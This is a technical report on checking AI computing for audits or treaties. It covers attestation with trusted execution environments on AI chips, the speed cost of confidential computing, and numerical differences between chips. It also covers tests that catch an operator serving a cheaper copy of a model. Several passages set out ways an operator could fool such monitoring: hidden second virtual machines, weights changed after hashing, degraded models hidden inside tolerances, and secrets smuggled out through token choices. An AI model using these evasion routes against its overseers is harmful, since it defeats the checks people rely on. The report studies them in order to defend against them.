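A matching hash identifies the software without showing what it does. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an AI assistant in one of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a CPU TEE, and confirms that the right program has loaded. The assistant calls Anthropic's Claude over the internet, so the user's messages are hidden from Amazon but reach Anthropic. The attestation works as intended, but the user would have to read the program to find out where the messages go.

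An auditor who wants to know whether software obeys a policy must examine the source code and confirm that it produced the program the chip measured. The best way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the same source and get an identical program. Software for running AI models is complex and often secret, which makes this harder.

The measurement may also be incomplete. The security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design for private AI and, according to Gloria Z, heavily emphasized such gaps. Start-up options and environment variables can change what a program does, so the hash must cover them too. Software can also change after it starts, if someone breaks into the operating system and swaps a file.

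A hash of the model's weights can also be misleading if the server changes the weights after hashing them. For example, a server might hash the weights as it reads them from disk, then convert them to a less precise format to save memory. The attestation report would show the approved weights, but users would get answers from the less precise copy. Auditors struggle to detect this kind of substitution by asking the model questions.

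Wang and colleagues raise another problem. Some designs protect each command to the accelerator separately, such as a memory copy or a multiplication. But a neural network is a sequence of dependent operations, and a malicious host could insert, change or reorder commands that are each valid on their own. Wang and colleagues propose that the owners of the model and the data use their keys to protect the whole sequence. Their proposal builds on a Huawei design called GuardAIn.

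Finally, a report covers only one deployment, and the operator may have others. The hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines, can start a second confidential virtual machine running a different model beside the approved one. The isolation that protects users' data in each machine also hides the second from an auditor who has only the first one's report, which is a serious gap for any rule that limits total computing. The operator might also run the approved software on most servers but send a particular user's requests to a server running different software. Publishing every software release in a public log makes this harder, because users can check that they are all connecting to the same version.

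### The main designs compared

| Designer | What the hardware protects | Jobs on many chips | Who signs the report | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, H100 and later | Work on the GPU and traffic between CPU and GPU | Each GPU has its own report, which software on the CPU can collect | Nvidia for the GPU, the CPU's maker for the virtual machine | Bounce buffers add time on the H100 |
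| AMD | Virtual machines on EPYC CPUs, with an extension for attached accelerators; root of trust planned for future GPUs | Depends on the accelerator | AMD for the CPU | Depends on the accelerator |
| Google, TPU 8tx (2027) | Data in CPU memory and in transit, with isolation on the TPU | Claimed for a host and several TPUs, with few details | AMD for the CPU; AMD's announcement names nobody for the TPU | Almost none, by Google's account |
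| Amazon, Trainium | Nitro Enclaves protect software on the CPU; protection on Trainium unclear | Unclear | Amazon for the enclave | Unclear |
| Huawei, Ascend | Model, data and order of tasks, without needing a CPU TEE | Unclear | Root of trust in the Ascend chip | Unclear |

Where an entry is unclear, the designer may still have the feature.

Wang and colleagues also listed the 44 accelerators on which researchers had built or simulated TEEs, and 34 of them had no attestation. For seven more, mostly reprogrammable chips, the TEE's designers had added attestation themselves. Only three had attestation from their makers: the H100, Huawei's Ascend 910A and Graphcore's GC200.

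This list reflects what researchers had in their laboratories, so it is a poor guide to what data centres contain. The AMD entries are two Radeon graphics cards, the Google entries are simulations of the first and third TPU generations, and Trainium doesn't appear. The list also shows that Nvidia's lead in attestation is recent. Of the 19 Nvidia products listed, only the H100 has attestation from Nvidia.

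Services for the public already use Nvidia's confidential computing. Google Cloud says it hosts Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices on remote servers. Google's Titan chip checks the server's boot process, Intel's TDX protects the work on the CPU, and Nvidia's confidential computing protects the work on Blackwell GPUs, so an outsider relying on this system must trust security hardware from three companies. Google also mentions an open-source host stack, which lets outsiders examine more of the software.

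Huawei's GuardAIn puts the encryption engine, the root of trust and the controller in the accelerator itself, so it works with any CPU, including one without a TEE. An auditor would then not have to trust the CPU maker, but Huawei would have more influence over the evidence. AMD's CPUs have a mature TEE, and Wang and colleagues report that AMD plans to build Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, into future GPUs.

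The table also does not show how designs differ in protection against someone with physical access to the machine. Thirty of the 51 designs in the survey leave some memory or connection exposed to such a person. Where the memory chips sit separately on the board, an attacker can attach probes and read the data. Wang and colleagues consider the risk minimal for high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor, even without encryption. They place the H100 in this group. A cloud customer can probably accept that judgement, since the cloud company has little reason to take its own GPUs apart. Under a treaty, the operator is the suspect and has the hardware in its own building, so physical attacks that are unusual in ordinary business become much more likely.

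### Google's TPU 8tx

Google announced the TPU 8tx together with AMD on 9 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* reports that it will be available in 2027, and that Google's chip chief, Amin Vahdat, described it as a reconfiguration rather than a completely new silicon design. It uses the same accelerator chip as the TPU 8t, Google's training system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, an AMD EPYC processor replaces Axion, Google's own CPU, and the TPU 8i's Boardfly network replaces the three-dimensional grid that connects 8t chips.

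AMD's processor encrypts the memory of each virtual machine with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). The system checks a TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to that memory. According to AMD, prompts, weights and intermediate data then stay encrypted in the CPU's memory and in transit among the host and the accelerators. While the TPU is computing, AMD promises only "hardware isolation", meaning that circuits block access to the data. This is expected, because the TPU's multipliers need unencrypted numbers.

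Google chose AMD's Epyc CPU for this over its own Axion chips. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests this is because Google's tested confidential-computing software so far runs only on AMD and Intel processors. Google hasn't confirmed this explanation, but it is plausible. Google's documentation lists no Axion machine that supports confidential virtual machines, and its security experts have already reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth. Even though Google designs both CPUs and accelerators, using Axion would have required it to qualify a new chain of trust before customers relied on it.

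Before the 8tx, Google had already mentioned TPU enclaves in the design of its own private AI service, as Gloria Z notes. The 8tx will give cloud customers hardware-enforced protection, whereas Google's documentation in November 2026 still stated that TPUs couldn't be attached to confidential virtual machines. Selected customers will also be able to install the 8tx in their own data centres, according to TechRadar. A model's owner could then let somebody else operate the chips, releasing the weights only after checking the chips' attestation.

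The 8tx's recommended uses limit how much it can help an auditor. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* recommends it for confidential inference (running a finished model to answer users) and for small-scale training. Google aims the 8t, with up to 9,600 chips in one group, at large-scale training. The new protection will therefore reach data centres that serve an approved model sooner than those that train its successor.

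According to TechRadar, Google had also left key security information unpublished at the time of the announcement. AMD mentions protection for data moving among the host and accelerators, but it doesn't explain how the system secures traffic on the Boardfly network between TPUs. The security of that traffic matters for any model spread over several chips.

### How much speed does confidential computing cost?

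Google claims that the 8tx has almost no performance penalty and up to two times lower latency than the 8t, according to Business Standard's *TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. The comparison with the 8t doesn't isolate the effect of security on performance, because the 8tx also has a faster-responding network that could hide a slowdown from encryption. A better test would be to run the same job on the same 8tx with confidential computing on and off, but customers can't try this until the hardware is available.

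Wang and colleagues simulated a different design, in which an AI accelerator and the CPU it is attached to encrypt their memory in different ways. They ran language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters in the simulation. Exchanging security data between the two devices increased the time to produce the first word by 48–73%. The rest of the answer took 40–45% longer to produce.

Most of this overhead comes from a mismatch in block size. A CPU reads memory in pieces of 64 bytes, and a typical scheme stores 16 bytes of security data with each piece, 8 to detect old data that someone has put back and 8 to detect tampering. An accelerator reads much larger blocks. With the CPU's scheme, it would need 16,384 sets of security data for one megabyte, which take up another quarter of a megabyte. A scheme designed for accelerators can use one set for a large block, but the system then has to convert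 between schemes whenever data passes from the CPU to the accelerator.

These figures are probably too high for the H100 and perhaps for the 8tx. Both use high-bandwidth memory, and leaving that memory unencrypted avoids much of the conversion. The slowdown should also be smaller when a server loads the weights once and then exchanges only short prompts and answers with the CPU. The simulation is better evidence that a poor match between CPU and accelerator can cause a large slowdown than of how much slowdown customers see today.

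### Does volume pay for security?

The 2020 argument about fixed costs depends on how many chips a designer makes. A hypothetical $50 million of security work would add $1,000 to the cost of each chip if the designer made 50,000 of them, and $10 if it made 5 million. For the largest designers, the added cost per chip would be small. Spread over the TPU v6e chips Google bought in the third quarter of 2025, the same $50 million would add less than $70 per chip.

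The record so far fits the argument only loosely. Graphcore sold far fewer chips than Nvidia, yet its GC200 is one of the three devices in the survey with complete attestation from the vendor. The security hardware for that design, which Microsoft helped develop, sits on the circuit board beside the accelerator. Nvidia sold gaming cards in enormous numbers for years without this kind of attestation. The owner of a gaming card usually owns the whole computer too, and has little reason to pay for protection against its operator. Demand for attestation seems to matter at least as much as sales volume. Gloria Z is hopeful about demand, because companies that sell private AI services already have a commercial reason to build much of what an auditor would need.

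Volume also does nothing about the slowdown, which recurs on every chip that runs in confidential mode. A rough formula for the cost per chip is

cost per chip = design cost ÷ number of chips + slowdown × price of a chip

where the slowdown is the extra time a job takes, and the buyer makes up for it with extra chips. Take an Nvidia B200 at $37,000 and an assumed slowdown of 5%, about the same as in the 2020 enclave experiment. The buyer then loses $1,850 per chip. With a $50 million design cost, the slowdown becomes the larger of the two costs above roughly 27,000 chips. At 5 million chips the design work costs $10 a chip and the slowdown still costs $1,850. For a large designer, then, it is worth spending much more on the design if that makes confidential computing faster.

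Google's approach with the 8tx suggests that a secure product may not need a large production volume of its own. ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026) quotes Google distinguishing between designing a chip, which takes several years, and building a system from the computing, networking and storage around it. Tom's Hardware reports that Google can deliver such systems in months. If integration cost $5 million, again an invented figure, and Google built 8tx systems containing 50,000 chips in total, the cost would be $100 a chip instead of $1,000.

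But someone still had to pay for the other work. AMD developed SEV for its server CPUs and recovers the cost from a much larger market than confidential TPUs. The TPU also needs a way to prove its identity. If Google had already built one into the 8t silicon, it can spread the cost over every 8t it makes. The 8tx is therefore weak evidence against the 2020 argument. It shows that a low-volume product can reuse security features developed for high-volume parts, which helps Google but would help a small designer only if it could buy similar parts.

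### One TEE for several kinds of accelerator

Most research designs don't transfer easily from one chip to another. Of the 51 designs that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 43 protect only one type of accelerator and 40 need a particular CPU architecture. Only 12 teams released their source code. A data centre that adds a new brand of accelerator may therefore have to develop protections for it almost from scratch.

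One way around this is to leave both devices unchanged and put a security controller on the PCIe connection between them. HETEE, from 2020, worked this way with CPUs and accelerators that had no TEE. A 2025 design called ccAI pairs a similar controller with a CPU TEE, and its developers used it with four accelerators from Nvidia, one from Tenstorrent and one from the Chinese company Enflame. The controller has its own root of trust, encrypts the traffic and blocks commands that the job's owner hasn't authorised.

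This could suit an auditor of a data centre with a mix of chips, since the same controller and form of report might work for all of them. It would also help with chips already installed. However, the accelerator's own memory stays unencrypted, and Wang and colleagues count both designs among those exposed to an attacker with probes. The auditor also has to trust the controller's maker and make sure that nobody has connected an accelerator in a way that bypasses the controller.

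Other designs put the common part in privileged software on the CPU. Cronus and ACAI do this for Arm processors and support several kinds of accelerator. Wang and colleagues recommend such software to cloud companies that buy accelerators from other firms, because these companies can install and update it without changing the hardware. The method still depends on the CPU's security features, so it reduces the work of supporting a new accelerator more than the work of supporting a new CPU.

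Standards could spread the cost most widely. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, has defined a protocol called TDISP for connecting a confidential virtual machine to an outside device. A security manager on the accelerator first proves its identity to its counterpart on the CPU, using a protocol called SPDM, and the two agree on keys. The CPU then assigns all or part of the accelerator to one virtual machine. Another protocol, IDE, encrypts the data on the PCIe connection and detects changes to it. The accelerator can then read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so the system no longer needs a bounce buffer.

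AMD, Intel and Arm have each designed a version of this for their CPUs. In principle, an accelerator designer who implements the standard once can connect to all three companies' CPUs, and a CPU designer can support many accelerators without special work for each. AMD says the system checks the TPU 8tx before giving it direct access to memory, which resembles this procedure, though AMD's announcement doesn't name the standard. If most designers adopted the standard, much of the extra cost of securing several architectures would disappear.

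The standard covers only the connection between the CPU and the accelerator. A large model also sends data between accelerators, often over networks each designer has developed for its own chips, and the designer still has to build the protection for those networks itself.

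## Can an auditor repeat a computation on a different chip?

An auditor can usually repeat a model's answers on a different chip, but can't expect identical numbers. Even the same chip may give slightly different results when it runs the same job twice. With enough text, tests that allow for these differences can still detect a cheaper copy of a model. Identical numbers require the same chip architecture and software, or a program that imitates the original chip. Training is harder to check this way than answers to users, because small differences build up from step to step.

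### Why the same sum can have two answers

Computers store most of a neural network's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The 16-bit format FP16 has 11 of them. It can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but only the even ones between 2,048 and 4,096. The number 2,049 lies exactly halfway between two numbers that FP16 can represent, and the standard rule picks the one whose last binary digit is zero, here 2,048. The result of adding three numbers then depends on the order:

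(2048 + 1) + 1 → 2048 + 1 → 2048

2048 + (1 + 1) → 2048 + 2 → 2050

In the upper line, the computer rounds away each 1 separately. In the lower line, it adds the two 1s first, and their sum, 2, is too large to be rounded away. Numerical nondeterminism refers to the small differences that appear when a computer does the same calculation in another order or on another chip.

Adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a rounding error as large as the correct answer. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in FP16. If the computer adds the two large numbers first, they cancel and the result is 1. If it first adds 1 to −65,504, the sum rounds back to −65,504 and the final result is 0.

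Each output of a matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, is a sum of many products. AI chips usually keep the running total in a more precise format than FP16, so the rounding errors are much smaller than in these examples. But a small error can still change the text. A language model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny error can reverse their order. Each token depends on the ones before it, so after one reversal the rest of the answer may be different.

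### Where the differences come from

A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of threads and then combines their partial results. Some programs let each thread add its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which threads finish first. The result can then vary between runs on the same chip, even with the same software and input. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran one such operation 10,000 times on an AMD chip and got three different outputs. On an Nvidia chip, the same operation gave the same output every time.

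Results can also vary with batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software may split up a sum differently for a batch of 4 than for a batch of 16, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on a large Qwen model. The runs produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the highest-scoring token. The effect can be stronger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Those parts have limited capacity, so other people's requests can affect which ones process a given token.

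The software library also matters, because two libraries may split the same multiplication differently or use different approximations. For one of the three models that Karvonen and colleagues tested, changing the inference software on an Nvidia H200 altered the output more than switching to an older A100 did. An auditor may therefore get closer to the original output by matching the library than by matching the chip.

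The last cause is the chip's own arithmetic. Nvidia's GPUs do most matrix multiplication in Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers. Nvidia doesn't fully document how they add up the products, but Badash and colleagues worked it out by experiment. For each output of a 16-by-16 block, a chip with the Ampere architecture adds the running total and the first eight products, then adds the other eight. A Hopper chip adds the total and all sixteen products at once. Hopper also keeps 25 binary digits during the addition, while Ampere keeps 24. Both architectures cut off any further digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

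They give an example in which two Nvidia chips disagree:

65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The true answer is 0.002. An L40S (Ada Lovelace architecture) returned 0, and an A100 (Ampere) returned 0.0020. This can happen because the leading binary digit of 0.001 is 25 places below that of 65,504, so a unit that keeps 24 places drops both small products, while one that keeps 25 retains them.

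But the example doesn't quite fit the paper's findings. Badash and colleagues report that Ada Lovelace follows the same structure as Ampere, so both chips should return 0 under the rules they recovered, while a Hopper chip should return about 0.0020. Perhaps the software passed the products to the A100 in a different order. The example shows how one binary digit can change a result, but it is weaker evidence about which chips differ.

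### How often do chips from different companies disagree?

The broadest comparison comes from Wen and colleagues. They collected about 4,000 real models, cut them into pieces and recombined the pieces at random into 100,000 new ones. They ran these with the same random inputs on chips from five companies, using PyTorch. They counted two outputs *a* and *b* as equal if

|*a* − *b*| ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0001 × |*b*|

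so an output of 1 could differ by up to 0.0006.

About 88,000 of the models ran on all five platforms. On the H200, the baseline, about 2.5% of the models failed, mostly because the random inputs made no sense for the model. On the Huawei and Apple chips, more than 10% failed because the platform didn't support an operation the model needed. The table compares the platforms. Its last column covers a newer PyTorch mode that compiles a model in advance so that it runs faster.

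| Platform | Operations with hardware acceleration | Models that disagreed with the H200 | Models that failed to compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 488 | baseline | under 0.1% |
| AMD MI300X | 488 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Intel Max 1100 | 449 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 407 | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Apple M4 Pro | 332 | 14.1% | 2.2% |

Many of these disagreements have little to do with rounding. Wen and colleagues found 13 faulty operations on the Huawei platform and 11 on Apple's. A common Apple operation that adds elements around the edge of a block of data corrupted existing values when the added edge was very large. The results of undefined calculations also differ between platforms. When a program divides a positive whole number by zero, Nvidia's chip returns 4,294,967,295, Apple's returns 0, and AMD's returns the original number plus one.

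Vendors can repair faulty software, so the 5.1% for Huawei could change. The random recombination also probably raises the rates, because it produces stranger calculations than a commercial language model would contain. But the 99.8% agreement between AMD and Nvidia is within a tolerance, and far fewer outputs may have matched digit for digit. The comparison also leaves out Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, the in-house chips an auditor is most likely to encounter.

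Repeating a computation on a different chip could also produce a false match. AMD's platform reported about 1,700 fewer errors than Nvidia's for models that tried to read data outside the permitted range. Instead, it often kept running and returned plausible-looking output. An auditor who repeated such a job on an AMD chip might accept the result even though the original chip would have reported an error.

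In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) looked at rounding effects more directly. They ran four language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on three Nvidia GPUs (the A100, RTX A6000 and H200) and on Huawei's Ascend 910. They processed each test prompt in a batch with other questions, which they changed over 50 runs. They measured how much the probability of each candidate token varied, up to the point where the runs began to produce different text.

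About 90% of the probabilities hardly moved, and roughly 1% varied by as much as five percentage points. The variation grew with batch size and was almost the same on all four chips. Nearly all of it affected tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains why. With two candidate tokens, a small change in the difference between their scores has this effect:

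change in probability ≈ *p* × (1 − *p*) × change in score difference

If the score difference changes by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 2.5 percentage points and a probability of 0.99 by about 0.1 percentage points. Rounding therefore matters most when the probability is near 0.5, and an auditor should expect some results to differ there even if the original computation was reported honestly.

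Fu and colleagues measured how much each chip's outputs vary when it repeats a computation. Their results suggest that Huawei's Ascend 910 varies no more than Nvidia's H200, but they don't show that the two chips' outputs match. If an auditor finds a larger gap than this between the two chips, the cause is more likely to be a difference in software or design than random variation in Huawei's chip.

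### Exact matching on one architecture

One remedy is to remove the causes of variation until honest runs match in every digit. Batch-invariant kernels remove some of these causes. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and a batch-invariant one adds numbers in the same order however many requests the server is handling. According to Karvonen and colleagues, such kernels can eliminate much of the nondeterminism on fixed hardware. If the model, software and device stay the same, the auditor only has to rerun the job once and check that the results are equal.

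In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service they built on this principle. The service fixes the GPU architecture, the driver and library versions, the order of every addition and the seed for random choices. The operator signs a record of these settings with each answer so that someone else can recreate them. Alves and colleagues also had to turn on error-correcting memory, because faulty memory had changed some results during testing.

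Researchers ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with Nvidia H100s and compared fingerprints of the scores and text. All 10,000 runs matched. In separate tests, running other jobs on the same GPU or changing the batch size by 20% made no difference. The extra delay was about 1.8%. But none of the results matched between an A100 and an H100.

The 0% match rate overstates how much the results differed. The fingerprints cover every digit of the scores, so one changed digit produces a mismatch, and the scores differed by only about one part in ten million. Much of the text may have been the same. The low overhead also needs independent confirmation, because the figure comes from the developer's own tests on one inference engine. Badash and colleagues warn that disabling nondeterministic features often slows the work significantly.

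Exact matching is valuable because a single mismatch is evidence of a fault or a fraud. An auditor can then catch rare cheating with a modest sample. If the operator tampers with a fraction *f* of its answers and the auditor reruns *n* of them at random, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of answers are altered, rerunning 300 answers chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one altered answer. Penalties can further reduce the number of checks needed. In Alves and colleagues' scheme, operators put up a deposit, which they lose if they are caught cheating. Cheating becomes unprofitable when the chance of a check is greater than *G* ÷ (*G* + *S*), where *G* is the gain from cheating and *S* is the lost deposit. If the deposit is nine times the gain, checking a little over 10% of answers is enough.

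An auditor can match the operator's results exactly only on chips with the same architecture. Alves and colleagues propose a separate pool of checking machines for each architecture, so a data centre with three architectures would need three pools. Even on identical chips, a different driver or library could break the match. The operator also has to accept the fixed software. For a company that tunes its own code for speed, this may be a greater burden than the 1.8% delay.

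### Imitating the original chip

Badash and colleagues imitate the arithmetic of the operator's chip on an ordinary CPU, so the auditor doesn't need the same chip. Their system, Hawkeye, runs chosen numbers through a Tensor Core and uses the results to determine the hidden steps. For example, to find how many digits the chip keeps, Hawkeye adds 1, −1 and a very small number. The sum should equal the small number. Hawkeye shrinks this number until the chip returns zero, which shows where the chip starts to discard digits.

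Other tests show which products the chip adds together, whether it rounds or cuts off digits, and how it handles numbers close to zero. The researchers built these rules into a simulator for Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace GPUs, in 16-bit formats and one 8-bit format. On 100,000 random 16-by-16 matrix multiplications, the simulator matched the GPU in every digit. The auditor only needs to know which GPU the operator used, and the operator doesn't have to change its software.

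Imitating another chip is slow. An Apple M4 Pro processor took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, which is about 137 billion operations, depending on the chip and number format that it imitated. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion operations per token, so at the same rate the matrix multiplications would take about six seconds a token, or 50 minutes for an answer of 500 tokens. An auditor could do this for a few disputed answers. It also takes far less time than a cryptographic proof that the operator ran the model correctly. Karvonen and colleagues cite one proof system that takes 803 seconds for a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation.

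Nobody has yet shown that this works for a complete model. Badash and colleagues leave that for future work because some operations need further reverse engineering. One of these is attention, which lets a language model relate each token to earlier ones. The simulator also needs the order in which the operator's software divides a large multiplication into small blocks, and each new architecture needs another round of tests. The researchers expect their method to work on other companies' chips but have tried it only on Nvidia's.

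If emulation extends to whole models, it would ease the trade-off between matching an operator's results and avoiding reliance on the same product. The auditor could compare results digit for digit using a machine from another company. A backdoor that changed the GPU's answers only in rare cases would then show up as a mismatch, as long as the CPU didn't share it.

### Tests that tolerate small differences

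Karvonen and colleagues take a different approach and ask whether an operator's answers are closer to honest variation than to cheating. Their main test, Token-DiFR, uses the way language models choose tokens. The server adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor with the same model and seed can calculate nearly the same totals. For each token in the operator's answer, the test computes

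gap = highest total in the auditor's calculation − total of the operator's token

The gap is zero when both sides choose the same token, which happens more than 98% of the time. If the auditor's best token has a total of 7.30 and the operator's has 7.28, rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.02. If the operator's token had a total of 4.10, the gap would be 3.20 and much more suspicious. The test limits the influence of extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold from honest runs. The check takes less chip time than the original work because the auditor processes the finished answer in a single pass instead of generating it token by token.

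The researchers tested three open models with 2,000 prompts each. For honest variations, they switched between H200 and A100 GPUs, and between one GPU and four. They then introduced changes that an operator might make to save money or by mistake. They quantised the model's weights to 4 bits and stored the cache, the model's working memory of the conversation, in 8 bits. They also used the wrong random seed and raised the temperature, which controls how random the choices are, from 1.0 to 1.1.

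The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models, when the honest runs include both A100s and H200s. A score of 1 means the test separates cheating from honest runs perfectly while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest batches, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
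| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The test reliably detects 4-bit weights, a substitution that text classifiers tend to miss, within about 1,000 tokens, or a few pages of text. Detecting the 8-bit cache takes up to 10,000 tokens, and the test does not detect the small change in temperature. An auditor who checks 1,000 batches a day and accepts a 1% false-alarm rate will investigate about ten legitimate batches every day.

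Simpler tests are easier to cheat. For example, an auditor could measure how likely the operator's text is under the approved model, without using the seed. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting the temperature of a degraded model until the average likelihood looked right, but Token-DiFR still detected the substitution. This is encouraging, though they tried only a few attacks. Badash and colleagues object that tests of this kind offer no formal guarantee, and that an operator might hide harmful changes within the permitted differences.

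If the operator cooperates, the auditor can also compare the model's internal values. In Activation-DiFR, the operator stores a compressed record of these values for some tokens, and the auditor recomputes them. This detects 4-bit weights from as few as two tokens, because the internal values differ even when the chosen token is the same. The method can't show that the operator chose its tokens properly, since a dishonest operator could write any text and then run the approved model over it to produce the record.

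Both versions need the model's weights, so an outsider can use them freely only on open models. Token-DiFR also needs the operator's seed, unless the user requests a temperature of zero, which makes the server add no randomness. But an operator could run the proper model for zero-temperature requests and a model that costs less to run for all others.

Karvonen and colleagues tried the zero-temperature version on five companies that sold access to Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Groq's results fell between those of an unmodified reference model and one with an 8-bit cache, which is consistent with the near-16-bit precision that Groq advertised. If Groq served the model on its own chips, the test worked on an architecture very different from a GPU's. Cerebras's results were further from the reference, but it used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. An auditor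 has to agree on details like the prompt format with the operator before attributing a gap to the chip or the company.

### The price of a wider tolerance

A tolerance that admits more kinds of chip also admits more kinds of cheating. Averaging over more tokens helps against random variation, but it can't remove a consistent difference between two chips. A rough formula shows the effect:

tokens needed ≈ (3*s* ÷ (*d* − *b*))²

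Here *s* is the typical variation in the gap from token to token, *d* is the average gap that the cheating causes, and *b* is the largest average gap that the auditor accepts from an honest chip. Suppose *s* is 0.25 and *d* is 0.05, close to the measured values for Qwen3-30B-A3B with 4-bit weights. If honest chips have no average gap, the auditor needs about 225 tokens. If the auditor accepts a gap of 0.02, roughly that of an honest A100 in the same experiment, it needs 625. At 0.04 it needs about 5,600, and at 0.05 no number of tokens is enough.

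The higher temperature in the table is one such case, since the score stays at 0.50 from 300 to 10,000 tokens. When the auditor and operator used the same type and number of GPUs and the same software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even that change.

The internal-value test required the operator to store more data when the auditor used a different chip. For the test to detect an 8-bit cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B with a score of at least 0.999, the operator had to store 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200s. When the operator used an A100 and the auditor an H200, it had to store 7.25 bytes per token, about 26 times as much. For a score of 0.9999, using different chips multiplied the storage by 80.

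An honest run on a different chip can produce larger extreme gaps than a dishonest run on the same type of chip. When the auditor used an H200, one in a thousand tokens from the honest A100 run had a gap above 4.02. For the dishonest H200 run, which used the 8-bit cache, that threshold was 1.80. The test could still tell the two runs apart because it limits the weight of rare large gaps, so its result depends more on how often the tokens differ.

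The two smaller models did not have this problem, and their results on the A100 and H200 were almost equally close to the auditor's. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so a tiny numerical difference may send a token to another part of the network and cause a much larger difference. The tolerance an auditor needs therefore depends on the model as well as the chips. It also depends on the software, since running Qwen3-30B-A3B with the Hugging Face library on an H200 gave a larger average gap from the auditor's results than using 4-bit weights with the usual software. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest group because including them would have made real substitutions hard to detect.

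Using several tests together can catch deviations that a single test misses. The simple likelihood test does detect the higher temperature, and a version of Token-DiFR that counts only the largest gaps detects an error affecting 1% of tokens that the standard average misses. But each extra test has its own false alarms. Five tests that each flag 1% of honest batches could flag up to 5% in total.

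An operator might also use the permitted differences to smuggle out information in ordinary answers. If it could choose freely among three tokens at 2% of positions, about as often as runs by honest operators differ, it could hide roughly 0.03 bits per token, or 4 kilobytes per million tokens. That is too slow for stealing a large model's weights but enough for leaking a password or an encryption key. A wider tolerance would let the operator hide more.

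### Why training is harder to repeat

When an auditor checks an answer, differences don't accumulate from one token to the next. The auditor uses the operator's recorded text as input, so each token starts from the same preceding words on both machines. Training has no such natural reset. Each step changes the model's weights slightly, and the next step starts from the changed weights. A simple model of the growth is

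difference after *n* steps = initial difference × (1 + *g*)ⁿ

where *g* is the growth per step. Take an initial difference of one part in ten million and an invented growth rate of 1% per step. After 100 steps the difference is still below three parts in ten million. After 1,000 steps it is about 0.2%, and after 1,600 steps it is almost as large as the weights themselves. Real training may amplify differences faster or slower, or even reduce them at times, but two honest runs can end with clearly different models. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained the same image-recognition network several times with identical settings and got substantially different weights. Higher precision reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

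The auditor can ask the developer to save the weights regularly, then restart training from one saved copy, run it for a short stretch, and compare the result with the next copy. More frequent copies make the comparison easier but take up more storage, which is also a concern for the training records in treaty proposals. The auditor also needs the training data in the right order and must be able to reproduce how the original machines combined their results.

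Badash and colleagues describe an earlier method by Srivastava and others that stops small differences from accumulating. The developer rounds intermediate results to a coarser precision and records its rounding decisions, which the auditor then follows. This makes honest runs on different GPUs agree, but the record takes a great deal of storage. Hawkeye could in principle avoid the need for this record. At its measured speed, however, emulating a training run would take far too long, so an auditor could use it only for tiny samples.

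Differences between vendors are probably more serious in training too. Most of the faulty Huawei operations Wen and colleagues found belong to the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to change the weights. The Huawei and Apple platforms also lack accelerated versions of some common training operations. Wen and colleagues, like Fu and colleagues, tested only single chips, whereas a large training run spreads its calculations over thousands. The evidence that training can be checked across vendors is therefore much weaker than the evidence that answers can be.

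### Which checks need the same chip?

An auditor can check whether a data centre is serving a cheaper copy of the approved model without identical hardware, though having it is convenient. Using a different GPU with the same software, the auditor can detect 4-bit weights within about 1,000 tokens, and a data centre saves little money by cheating on only a few answers. The same hardware matters more when the suspected change is subtle or rare, or when a dispute concerns a single answer, because the auditor then needs an exact match, which requires the same architecture or a reliable emulator of it. For training, the same architecture is close to necessary at present, except perhaps for short stretches between saved copies of the weights.

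A mixed data centre doesn't rule out these checks, but the auditor should avoid using one wide tolerance for every chip. Otherwise an operator could run a degraded model on its H200s and still pass, because the tolerance would be wide enough to allow for the larger differences on A100s. A separate reference machine and threshold for each architecture would prevent this. The operator would also have to state which chip produced each answer, and the auditor would need some way to confirm it, such as a signed report from the chip.

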